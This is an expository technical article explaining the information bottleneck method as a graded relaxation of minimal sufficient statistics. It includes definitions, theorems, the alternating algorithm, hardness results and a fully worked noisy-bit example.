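# The information bottleneck as a graded relaxation of minimal sufficiency

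## What is a minimal sufficient statistic, and why relax it?

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a method for summarising an observed variable X while keeping what it tells you about a target variable Y. The summary T is computed from X alone, possibly with some randomness, and should be small but still informative about Y. The method has since become a tool in machine learning and the basis of a disputed theory of deep neural networks. *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) describes a typical use, in which X is the words of a document, Y is its topic, and T groups the words into clusters that help identify the topic.

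The information bottleneck builds on an older idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary of the data that loses no information about the quantity under study. The bottleneck relaxes this idea by allowing a measured loss of that information. Defining "smallest" and "loses no information" precisely requires a few quantities from information theory.

### The basic quantities

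Suppose Y is the result of a fair coin flip. A witness reports it as X and gets it wrong one time in ten. A second person passes this report on as T and also makes an error one time in ten.

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about a variable X in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. After the witness has spoken, 0.47 bits remain.

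Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average number of bits that learning one variable tells you about the other. The witness's report provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y and is zero exactly when they are independent.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), measures how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Swapping the coins gives 0.53 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information between X and Y is the divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent.

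A Markov chain Y – X – T is a sequence in which T depends on Y only through X. The second person in the example never saw the coin, so the three variables form such a chain. Every such chain satisfies the data-processing inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so no processing of X can add information about Y. In the example, the two error rates combine to 18 per cent, and the second-hand report carries only 0.32 bits of information about the coin.

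### Sufficient and minimal

Ronald Fisher named and defined sufficiency in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). He described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing a mass of numbers with a few that ideally hold all of the relevant information. In one of his examples, a statistician estimates the spread of a normal population from either the average absolute deviation or the average squared deviation. Both give the right value in the limit, but the first method needs 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy because it loses some of the information in the sample. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the parameter, as is the case for the average squared deviation here.

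A function T of X is sufficient for Y when p(x|t,y) = p(x|t). Once you know t, the distribution of the data no longer depends on Y. Gayen and Kumar (2022) explain in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem...* that a person who has lost the data but kept t can generate a fresh sample from p(x|t) without knowing Y, and the new sample is as good as the old one for any inference about Y.

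For example, let Y be the unknown bias of a coin and X a sequence of ten flips. A sequence with h heads has probability Y^h (1 − Y)^(10−h), which depends on the sequence only through h. Given three heads, for instance, each of the 120 possible orders has probability 1/120 whatever the bias. So the number of heads is sufficient. The full sequence is also trivially sufficient, as is the pair consisting of the number of heads in the first five flips and the number in the last five.

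To exclude such wasteful choices, Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé introduced the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a sufficient statistic that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal, since it can be computed from the full sequence or from the pair of half-counts. The full sequence is not minimal, because it can't be computed from the number of heads.

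Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler translated both notions into information theory in 1951. As Shamir and colleagues report their result, T is sufficient exactly when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), that is, when the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. Among the sufficient statistics, the minimal ones have the lowest I(X;T). These two quantities recur throughout the subject under the names relevance, I(T;Y), and rate, I(X;T). The proof of the first part is short. For any summary T of X,

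I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T),

where the last term is the information X still holds about Y for someone who already knows T. It vanishes exactly when X and Y are independent given T, which is Fisher's condition. The identity also puts a number on failure, since a summary that is not sufficient falls short by exactly I(X;Y|T) bits. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, proved a version of this for settings more general than Kullback and Leibler's.

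Suppose every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the ten flips. The full sequence has a rate of 8.45 bits, and the number of heads has a rate of 3.46 bits. Both have a relevance of 1.23 bits. The other five bits of the sequence record the order of the flips, which gives no further information about the bias.

### Merging values, and how easily the merging fails

More concretely, a minimal sufficient statistic is a rule for sorting the values of X into classes, which merges two values exactly when they give the same distribution over Y. If a sufficient statistic T puts x and x′ into one class t, then knowing X adds nothing about Y beyond t, so p(y|x) = p(y|t) = p(y|x′). A sufficient statistic can therefore merge only values that give the same distribution over Y. Merging all such values gives the coarsest partition of X possible without losing information about Y, which is how *Information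 Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) describes the minimal sufficient statistic. John Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* makes the same point in another form. The distribution over Y given the data is a minimal sufficient statistic, because you can calculate it from any other sufficient one.

A minimal sufficient statistic merges two values of X only if they give exactly the same distribution of Y, and this requirement causes trouble. Suppose X has four equally likely values and Y is either 0 or 1. The table gives the chance that Y = 1 for each value of X, in three versions of the problem that differ by at most one part in a thousand.

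| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| X = 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| X = 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| X = 4 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Classes in the minimal sufficient statistic | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rate of the minimal sufficient statistic | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Information X has about Y | 0.397 bits | 0.397 bits | 0.397 bits |

In version A, the rule merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which halves the number of values without losing any information about Y. In version B, changing a single probability by 0.001 splits the second class. In version C, both classes have split, and the minimal sufficient statistic is a copy of X. Yet keeping the two classes of version A would lose less than two millionths of a bit of information about Y.

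Version C is also the normal case. If the probabilities vary continuously and no constraint makes them equal, exact ties have probability zero, so for almost every joint distribution over a finite X the minimal sufficient statistic is X relabeled. Even when the underlying probabilities do tie, frequencies from a finite sample seldom do. The definition remains useful where a known structure guarantees the ties, as independence does for the coin flips.

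### Growing samples

Even with such structure, exact compression usually fails as data accumulate. The number of heads stays a single number however long the sequence, and the question is which other problems behave so well. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which Georges Darmois published in a first version in 1935 and E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman each in 1936, answers it. For independent draws from one distribution, and under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the sample grows exists if and only if the distributions form an exponential family:

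p(x|θ) = Z(θ) exp[h(x) + w(θ)·f(x)],

where θ is the unknown parameter, f and w are lists of functions of fixed length, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Normal, Poisson and binomial distributions (the last with a known number of trials) are of this form.

An exponential family has a sufficient statistic of fixed length because the log-probability of a sample is the sum of the log-probabilities of its members. In this sum, the terms that involve both θ and the data depend on the data only through Σ f(xᵢ), which has the same length for ten observations as for ten million. For a normal distribution, Σ f(xᵢ) consists of the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares. The converse is more surprising. Each observation contributes a function of θ to the log-probability, and a small, fixed set of numbers can determine the sum of these functions only if they all lie in a space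 of few dimensions, which means the family has the exponential form.

The theorem is false without its regularity conditions. The set of possible observations must not depend on the parameter. For a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest observation is sufficient at every sample size, although the family is not exponential. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys's textbook stated the theorem without this condition. Some smoothness is also necessary, because otherwise one could interleave the digits of a thousand numbers into a single real number, which would count as a one-dimensional summary. Pitman and Koopman assumed that the density was differentiable, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971). The version in *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) instead requires the statistic to be locally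 Lipschitz, meaning that nearby data must have similar summaries.

The independence assumption is easier to relax. Wentworth extends the result to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers is sufficient in such a system, all variables except at most D of them and their neighbourhoods must still have the exponential form.

Outside the exponential families, a sufficient statistic may have to keep the whole sample. Gayen and Kumar give the example of a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, whose centre and width are unknown. Ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation then needs the entire sample. They also show that the sum and the sum of squares suffice if one estimates by maximising a different function of the data, so what counts as sufficient depends partly on the method of estimation. *Summary Statistics in Approximate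 Bayesian Computation* (2015) concludes that for models so complicated that researchers can only simulate them, low-dimensional sufficient statistics very probably do not exist, and one has to work with summaries that lose information.

Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, present this theorem as the reason for wanting something like the bottleneck. This argument is fair for continuous data but weaker for variables with finitely many values, the bottleneck's original setting. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, note that the distributions on k values always form an exponential family with k − 1 counts as the sufficient statistic, so the theorem rules nothing out in that case. The fragility of the definition is the better argument for relaxing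 it when the variables are finite.

### Two ways to relax the definition

One way to relax sufficiency is to fix a tolerance in advance and accept any summary whose error stays below it. Hayashi and Tan calculated how much storage this saves when the data are n independent draws from a distribution with d free parameters. Storing the exact counts takes about d log n bits, but about (d/2) log n bits are enough if the summary only has to let someone reconstruct the distribution of the data up to a small error. For a million coin flips, that means roughly 10 bits, plus a constant, instead of 20. Fewer bits are enough because n flips determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so the summary only needs to record it on a grid of about √n values. Loosening the tolerance further hardly helps, since the factor d/2 remains even if the permitted error is large. Work on natural latents also uses fixed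 thresholds. A natural latent is a variable that explains all the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from any one part alone.

The other way is to trade loss of information against the size of the statistic. Kullback and Leibler's 1951 paper contains an example, which the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) works through. An observation falls into one of four categories, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 under one hypothesis and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 under the other. The last two categories favour the first hypothesis equally, so merging them loses no information. If the statistician may keep only two groups, putting the first two categories together and the last two together preserves 91 per cent of the divergence between the hypotheses (summed over both directions), whereas separating the first category from the rest preserves 60 per cent.

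The information bottleneck replaces the limit on the number of groups with a weight on relevance against rate, and lets T be random. In version B of the table above, completely separating the values 3 and 4 adds half a bit of rate and about 0.0000006 bits of relevance. This beats merging them only if one bit about Y counts for more than about 890,000 bits about X.

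## How does the information bottleneck trade compression against relevance?

The exchange rate between bits about Y and bits about X, which came to about 890,000 in version B, is the one adjustable number in the information bottleneck. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, called it β and looked for the summary T that makes

L = I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

as small as possible. With a small β it pays to keep little about X. Raising β makes it worthwhile to spend more rate on information about Y.

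The motivating example for the information bottleneck is speech. A recording holds far more bits than a transcript, so someone who only wants the words can compress it by orders of magnitude more than lossless coding allows. Someone who wants to identify the speaker has to keep other features of the same recording. The user of the method therefore has to specify a second variable, which determines which features matter.

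### The set-up

Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution p(x,y) is known. In most applications it isn't, and people use sample frequencies instead. Given this distribution, one chooses only the encoder p(t|x), a table that gives the probability of each summary value t for each value x. The encoder depends only on X, so by the data-processing inequality the relevance I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

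T is a compression of X, and Shamir and colleagues warn against reading it as a hidden variable. A hidden-variable model assumes that T is a common factor that makes X and Y independent once it is known. The bottleneck makes no such assumption about how the data arose, and X usually still carries some information about Y given T.

One can also state the problem without β, as finding the lowest rate among all encoders with at least a given relevance. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner studied nearly this problem in 1975, for a different purpose in information theory.

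Papers differ on which term β multiplies. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, and *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) all maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T). Their β is the reciprocal of the one in the 1999 paper, and only values between 0 and 1 matter. A large β therefore means strong compression here but weak compression in the original.

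The rate is I(X;T). Storing T itself would require a rate of H(T), which is larger when the encoder is random. The random part of T has nothing to do with X, and a sender who encodes a long block of X values together does not have to send it.

### The link to rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, starts from a distortion function d(x,t), which scores how badly t stands in for x. For an image it might be the squared difference between the true and the reproduced brightness of a pixel. The theory then gives the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays under some limit. With a multiplier β, this means minimising

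I(X;T) + β · (average of d(x,t)).

The user has to choose the distortion function d, and this choice determines which features of X matter. Tishby and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the correct d for speech, because it depends on the listener's auditory system and on the sounds the listener grew up with.

In the bottleneck, the user supplies Y and a distortion function follows. The loss of relevance, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), equals H(Y|T) − H(Y|X), and writing out the two conditional entropies gives

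I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = Σ p(x,t) D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)].

The divergence on the right compares the distribution over Y of someone who knows x with that of someone who knows only t. Since I(X;Y) is fixed by the problem, minimising L is the same as minimising

F = I(X;T) + β · (average of D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

This is the rate-distortion formula with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distortion d. A summary value t represents x well if it leads to nearly the same predictions about Y as x does, even though the values it groups together may differ in other ways.

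The bottleneck also differs from ordinary rate-distortion theory, where the distortions are fixed in advance. Its distortions change with the encoder, because the prediction p(y|t) depends on which values of X the encoder sends to t. This makes the problem much harder to solve.

Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived the divergence rather than assuming it. This is true, but the derivation depends on their decision to measure relevance by mutual information. Zaidi, Estella-Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, remark that intuition motivated this decision and that a link to a well-posed coding problem came later. In that problem, as Asoodeh and Calmon describe it, Alice sees X, a noisy version of Y, and sends Bob a message of limited length. Bob assigns a probability to each value of Y and incurs a loss of log(1/q), where q is the probability he gave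 the true value. His lowest possible average loss is H(Y|T), so Alice helps him most by maximising I(T;Y). Over long blocks, the trade-off between message length and average loss is exactly the bottleneck's. If errors about Y are measured by a different loss, the divergence is no longer obviously the right distortion.

*The Dual Information Bottleneck* (Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2020) swaps the two distributions inside the divergence to obtain a method aimed at prediction. The swap makes p(y|t) a normalised geometric mean of the distributions p(y|x) instead of an ordinary average. In the paper's example with five values of X, the original method attains slightly more relevance than the dual at every rate.

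### The three equations

The best encoder follows from F by calculus. For a single value x, the part of F that its row of the table controls is

Σₜ p(t|x) [ log(p(t|x)/p(t)) + βD(x,t) ],

where D(x,t) is short for D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]. The entries of the row must add up to one, which brings in a multiplier λ(x). Setting the derivative with respect to p(t|x) to zero gives

log(p(t|x)/p(t)) + 1 + βD(x,t) = λ(x).

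Changing the encoder also shifts p(t) and p(y|t), but these shifts have no first-order effect on F. Both distributions are averages over the values of X, and these averages already are the choices that make F smallest for the given encoder. Solving for p(t|x) and writing down the two averages yields the self-consistent equations:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βD[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

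p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

Here Z(x,β) normalizes each row to sum to one, and the divergence is in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

Under the encoder equation, x is more likely to be assigned to t when t is common, and exponentially less likely as the predictions of Y from t move away from those from x. The parameter β sets how steep this penalty is. At β = 0 every x has the same probabilities p(t), so T carries no information about X. As β grows, the encoder assigns each x mostly to values of t whose predictions of Y nearly match those from x, and in the limit T becomes the minimal sufficient statistic.

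Tishby and colleagues call the solution exact but formal, since p(t|x) appears on both sides of its own equation, on the right through p(t) and p(y|t). The three equations are also only necessary conditions for optimality, and Agmon (2023) emphasises in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* that some encoders satisfy them without being optimal. The simplest example is a T that is independent of X. Every value of T then gives the same prediction, so for each x the divergences are equal across t, and the equations hold at every β.

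### The alternating algorithm

The equations suggest a procedure, which generalises the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for rate-distortion problems. One fixes β and a number of values for T, fills in a starting encoder (usually at random), and repeats these steps:

1. Average the encoder over X to get p(t) = Σₓ p(x)p(t|x).
2. Use Bayes' rule to get p(x|t) = p(t|x)p(x)/p(t), and with it the predictions p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x)p(x|t).
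3. Compute the divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] for every pair of x and t.
4. Compute the new encoder p(t|x) from the encoder equation, and return to step 1 unless it has stopped changing.

Each update minimises F over one of the three distributions while holding the other two fixed, so F never increases. F is also a sum of non-negative terms, so it cannot fall below zero, and its value therefore converges.

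The iterative algorithm may not reach the global minimum of F. In rate-distortion theory with a fixed set of representatives, the function to minimise is jointly convex in its arguments, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reaches the global minimum. F is convex in each of its three distributions separately but not jointly, so the algorithm is guaranteed to reach at most a local optimum, and different starting encoders can lead to different answers. In practice, people run the algorithm from several starting points, or solve the problem at one value of β and use the solution as the starting encoder for a nearby value. Agmon instead derived a differential equation for how an optimal encoder changes with β, which lets a program follow a known solution along the curve in small steps.

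A better algorithm will not remove this weakness in general, because Bruno and Vaccaro proved in October 2026 that computing the best attainable value of L is NP-hard for every fixed rational β above 1. They proved that the version with a limit on the rate is NP-hard too. In their proof, X is a random edge of a graph, given a direction, and Y is one of its endpoints, chosen at random. They construct the graph so that an encoder better than a certain simple one exists exactly if another graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other. Deciding whether a graph contains such a group is a standard NP-complete problem.

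Approximation is also hard, but only at fine precision. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within a threshold that shrinks slightly faster than 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of values of X, with a leading constant of about 1/100. With a thousand values, the threshold is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. The result therefore does not rule out fast methods that are accurate to, say, a hundredth of a bit on problems of that size. It also concerns the worst case, and a given data set may be far from that.

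### The information curve

The information curve gives, for each rate R, the highest relevance that any encoder with I(X;T) ≤ R attains. Asoodeh and Calmon collect its general properties. It starts at zero and reaches I(X;Y) by R = H(X), where T can be a copy of X. It never rises above R or I(X;Y), and never drops below the straight line from the origin to the point (H(X), I(X;Y)). They also prove that T never needs more values than X has, which keeps the search finite.

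The curve is concave, so each additional bit of rate adds no more relevance than the one before. Given any two encoders, a third can use the first with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ for each x, and record in T which one it used. Its rate and relevance are the averages of theirs, weighted by θ and 1 − θ. Every point on the line segment between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the curve cannot lie below the segment.

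On a plot of relevance (vertical) against rate (horizontal), all encoders with the same value of L lie on a line of slope 1/β, and a lower L corresponds to a higher line. Minimising L means moving the line up until it only just touches the curve, at a point where the curve also has slope 1/β. At β = 4, for example, the best encoder is at the point where one more bit about X would add a quarter of a bit about Y. Raising β moves this point to the right, where the curve is flatter. When β ≤ 1, an encoder that discards everything is always optimal, because relevance never exceeds rate.

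If p(y|x) is above zero for every pair of values, the curve has no corners. Straight stretches can occur, and they cause a practical problem because all points on such a stretch share one β. The extreme case is a target that X fully determines, such as the correct label of an unambiguous image. The curve then rises with slope 1 up to H(Y) and is flat from there. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* shows that every β above 1 (below 1 in that paper's notation) leads to the corner, where T keeps exactly the information in Y. At β = 1, all points on the sloped part are equally good. Scanning through values of β therefore finds only the two ends of the sloped part, although encoders for the points between them exist.

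Exact formulas for the curve are rare, but Bruno and Vaccaro list a handful. If Y is a copy of X that is erased with probability ε, the curve is the straight line (1 − ε)R up to R = H(X). If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the best T is X with Gaussian noise added, and the relevance at rate R, in nats, is ½ log[1/(1 − ρ² + ρ²e^(−2R))].

### A noisy bit, worked in full

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.1, as in the earlier example of the coin and its witness. Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p, and a⋆b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) for the probability that exactly one of two independent flips with probabilities a and b happens. Then I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

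Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv found the best trade-off for this problem in the 1970s, in a result known as Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. Suppose T has rate R, so that on average 1 − R bits of uncertainty about X remain. For a particular value t, let q be the probability that X = 1. The uncertainty about X is then h(q), and the uncertainty about Y is h(0.1 ⋆ q). Wyner and Ziv showed that the uncertainty about Y is a convex function of the uncertainty about X. For a fixed average uncertainty about X, the average uncertainty about Y is therefore lowest when every t leaves the same amount. With h⁻¹ for the inverse of h on the range from 0 to ½, this gives the curve

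I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.1 ⋆ h⁻¹(1 − R)).

An encoder that flips X with probability δ = h⁻¹(1 − R) leaves the same uncertainty for both values of t and so attains the curve, as *A Class of Nonbinary Symmetric Information Bottleneck Problems* (2021) also notes. Adding more noise of the same kind is therefore an optimal way to compress a noisy bit. The second person in the witness example is an optimal compressor, since no encoder with a rate of 0.531 bits has a relevance above that person's 0.32 bits.

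At R = 0.5 the flip probability is h⁻¹(0.5) = 0.11. The encoder is:

| | Probability of T = 0 | Probability of T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| X = 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Since 0.1 ⋆ 0.11 = 0.188, T agrees with Y 81 per cent of the time, and its relevance is 1 − h(0.188) = 0.303 bits. T thus keeps half of the information about X and 57 per cent of the information about Y. A more obvious way to halve the rate is to make T a perfect copy of X half of the time and blank otherwise, but its relevance is then only 0.266 bits.

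T takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, so its entropy is one bit, but encoding long blocks of X achieves the rate of half a bit per value. For a thousand values of X, a list of roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences is enough to almost always contain one that agrees with X in about 89 per cent of places, and identifying that sequence takes about 500 bits.

The value of β that belongs to this encoder follows from setting the derivative of L with respect to δ to zero. Agmon gives the resulting condition, which for a flip probability of 0.1 between X and Y is

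0.8 β log[(1 − 0.1⋆δ)/(0.1⋆δ)] = log[(1 − δ)/δ].

For δ = 0.11 this gives β = 1.79, and the encoder equation confirms it. The divergence between the predictions from X = 0 and those from T = 0 is 0.043 bits, while for X = 0 and T = 1 it is 1.731 bits. The penalties 2^(−1.79 × 0.043) = 0.95 and 2^(−1.79 × 1.731) = 0.117, divided by their sum, are 0.89 and 0.11 again. Other points on the curve follow in the same way:

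| β | Flip probability δ | Rate (bits) | Relevance (bits) | Share of I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.56 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 14% |
| 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 33% |
| 1.79 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 57% |
| 2.03 | 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 78% |
| 2.72 | 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 95% |

Below β = 1/0.64, or about 1.56, the best T carries no information at all. As δ approaches ½, the condition above reduces to 0.8² β = 1. The slope of the curve at the origin is therefore 0.64, so no encoder obtains more than 0.64 bits about Y for each bit about X. When β is below the threshold, this gain in relevance is too small to offset the loss of compression. Here 0.8 is the correlation between X and Y, and the Gaussian curve also starts with slope ρ². Such thresholds are the simplest instance of the phase transitions that occur along the curve in larger problems.

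Above the threshold, the optimum changes quickly with β. Relevance rises from zero to 78 per cent of the total between β = 1.56 and β = 2.03, so it is hard to reach a particular rate by adjusting β. It is easier to fix the rate and then find the corresponding β.

The example also shows that the alternating algorithm's result depends on its starting point. With β = 1.79 and an initial encoder that flips X with probability 0.3, the flip probability falls to 0.279 after one round, 0.137 after ten and 0.111 after twenty, close to the optimal 0.110. If the initial flip probability is exactly 0.5, the algorithm stays there because that encoder already solves the equations. However, its L is 0, whereas the optimal encoder has an L of −0.04.

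### Deterministic and variational versions

Random encoders are awkward for sorting things into definite groups. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, replace the rate I(X;T) in the objective with the entropy H(T). H(T) also counts the randomness the encoder adds, so that randomness no longer helps. They derive this version from a family of objectives, H(T) − αH(T|X) − βI(T;Y), which is the original bottleneck at α = 1. As α goes to 0, the encoder becomes deterministic and assigns each x to the t with the largest log p(t) − βD[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)].

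For the noisy bit, a deterministic T can only be constant or a copy of X, so every point between the first and last on the curve disappears. Once β exceeds 1/0.531, or about 1.88, the solution jumps from keeping no information about X to keeping all of it. When X has many values, there are more groupings to choose from, and the gap between the deterministic and stochastic versions can be much smaller.

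The variational version addresses another difficulty. For images or text, nobody can tabulate p(x,y) or sum over all x to obtain p(t) and p(y|t). Alexander Alemi and colleagues therefore used one neural network for the encoder p(t|x) and another for a guess q(y|t) at the predictions, along with a simple distribution r(t) in the place of p(t). Training minimises the average of

D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] − β log q(y|t),

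which one can estimate from samples. This replaces L by an upper bound, apart from a constant. A wrong r(t) overstates the rate by D[p(t) ‖ r(t)], and a wrong q(y|t) understates the relevance by the average divergence between p(y|t) and q(y|t). How far a trained network lies from the true curve depends on these two gaps, and the training loss alone does not reveal their size.

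## When does the bottleneck recover the minimal sufficient statistic?

Shamir and colleagues proved in 2010 that the minimal sufficient statistics are the representations T with the lowest rate, I(X;T), among those that keep all the information X has about Y. They therefore lie at the point where the information curve stops rising. For most joint distributions, minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) reaches this point only as β goes to infinity. The main exception is when X completely determines Y, in which case any β above 1 is enough.

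### The end of the curve

The theorem concerns a two-stage optimisation that first maximises relevance over all representations T of X, then minimises rate among the representations with maximal relevance. For discrete variables, the solutions are the minimal sufficient statistics of X for Y.

The highest possible relevance is I(X;Y), which T = X attains, so the first stage selects exactly the sufficient representations.

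Now let S be the class of X in the coarsest partition that loses no information about Y. A sufficient T merges only values of the same class, so S is a function of T, and the rate splits into

I(X;T) = H(S) + I(X;T|S).

The lowest rate a sufficient T can have is H(S), which S achieves. If a sufficient T is a function of X and the last term is zero, T is S with other labels. For the ten coin flips, H(S) is the entropy of the number of heads, 3.46 bits. If T is the full sequence, the last term is the five bits that encode the order of the flips.

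This final step needs T to be a function of X, a condition the theorem as stated omits. Suppose T records the number of heads together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. The extra toss leaves the relevance at 1.23 bits and the rate at 3.46 bits. Yet T is not a minimal sufficient statistic, because the number of heads does not determine the extra toss. Shamir and colleagues define sufficient statistics as deterministic functions but allow random representations in the optimisation, so their theorem holds only up to such irrelevant noise. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, avoid the problem by stating the theorem for deterministic functions only. The deterministic bottleneck also avoids it, because it penalises H(T), which the extra toss raises by one bit.

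At every finite β, and not just at the end of the curve, an optimal encoder treats values of X in the same class alike. Averaging any encoder p(t|x) over the class of x leaves the relevance unchanged, because the rest of X is independent of Y given the class, and it lowers the rate by I(X;T|S). One can therefore replace X by S before solving the problem.

### Continuous data

For a continuous X, a minimal sufficient statistic still has the lowest rate, but so do sufficient statistics that are not minimal. Cvitkovic and Koliander attribute this to I(X;f(X)) being infinite for any continuous, non-constant f. For every n, one can divide the range of f(X) into n equally likely cells. X determines the cell, so the mutual information is at least log n.

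Their example is two independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. The average of the draws is minimal sufficient, while the pair is sufficient but not minimal. Both the average and the pair have an infinite rate, so comparing rates does not distinguish them.

Cvitkovic and Koliander conclude that minimising the bottleneck objective for continuous X has no formal connection to minimal sufficient statistics. This is too strong if the encoder may add noise. A noisy encoder can have a finite rate, and the averaging argument then applies. Any rate used to encode the difference between the two draws is wasted, so the best encoder at a finite β outputs the average plus noise. As β increases, the noise shrinks and the rate rises. The connection therefore holds in the limit as β grows, although the two-stage optimisation fails at the end point itself.

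For a noiseless encoder f, such as an ordinary neural network, one method replaces the mutual information with a quantity that stays finite. This quantity is the differential entropy of f(X) minus the average logarithm of the factor by which f locally stretches volumes, and it falls whenever f(X) is processed irreversibly. A 20-layer image classifier trained with a small weight on this quantity was about as accurate as one trained normally, but took roughly eight times as long to train.

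### Why β usually has to go to infinity

The optimum does approach S as β grows. For any T that depends on X only through its class,

L(T) − L(S) = βI(S;Y|T) − H(S|T).

Here I(S;Y|T) is the relevance that T loses compared with S, and H(S|T) is the rate that it saves. The best T has an L no higher than that of S, so it loses at most H(S)/β bits of relevance. For the ten coin flips and β = 100, this is at most 0.035 of the 1.23 bits. As β → ∞, the loss vanishes and T becomes sufficient, and S has the lowest rate of all sufficient representations.

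At a finite β, however, S itself is usually not optimal, because sending a value x to a wrong cluster t′ with a small probability δ can improve the objective. The randomness adds about p(x) δ log(1/δ) to H(T|X) but changes H(T) only by an amount of order δ, so the rate H(T) − H(T|X) falls by roughly p(x) δ log(1/δ). The relevance falls by about p(x) δ D, where D is the divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t′)]. This divergence is finite as long as every outcome that can occur with x can also occur in t′. Since log(1/δ) grows without bound as δ shrinks, the rate saved then exceeds β times the relevance lost once δ is small enough.

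In version A of the earlier table, the values 1 and 2 of X give Y = 1 with probability 0.9, the values 3 and 4 give it with probability 0.2, and S groups X into these two pairs. The next table shows what happens if a share δ of the cases with X = 1 or X = 2 is assigned to the wrong cluster.

| Share δ in the wrong cluster | Rate saved (bits) | Relevance lost (bits) | Rate saved per bit of relevance lost |
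|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 0.0082 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00083 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00074 | 0.000083 | 8.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000011 | 0.00000083 | 12.9 |

The move lowers L whenever β is smaller than the number in the last column. That number rises by 2 each time δ falls by a factor of ten, so for every β, the move lowers L when δ is small enough.

The encoder equation gives a best share of about 2^(−1.65β), because the divergence from the first class to the second is 1.65 bits. The share is 0.3 per cent at β = 5, one in 95,000 at β = 10 and one in nine billion at β = 20. The error never reaches zero, but in this example it soon becomes negligible as β grows.

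The slope of the curve at the optimum is 1/β, which is positive at every finite β. Near full relevance, the last bits of rate add almost nothing to it, so the slope falls to zero as the curve reaches S. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) accordingly lists the sufficient encoder with a slope of zero and an infinite β.

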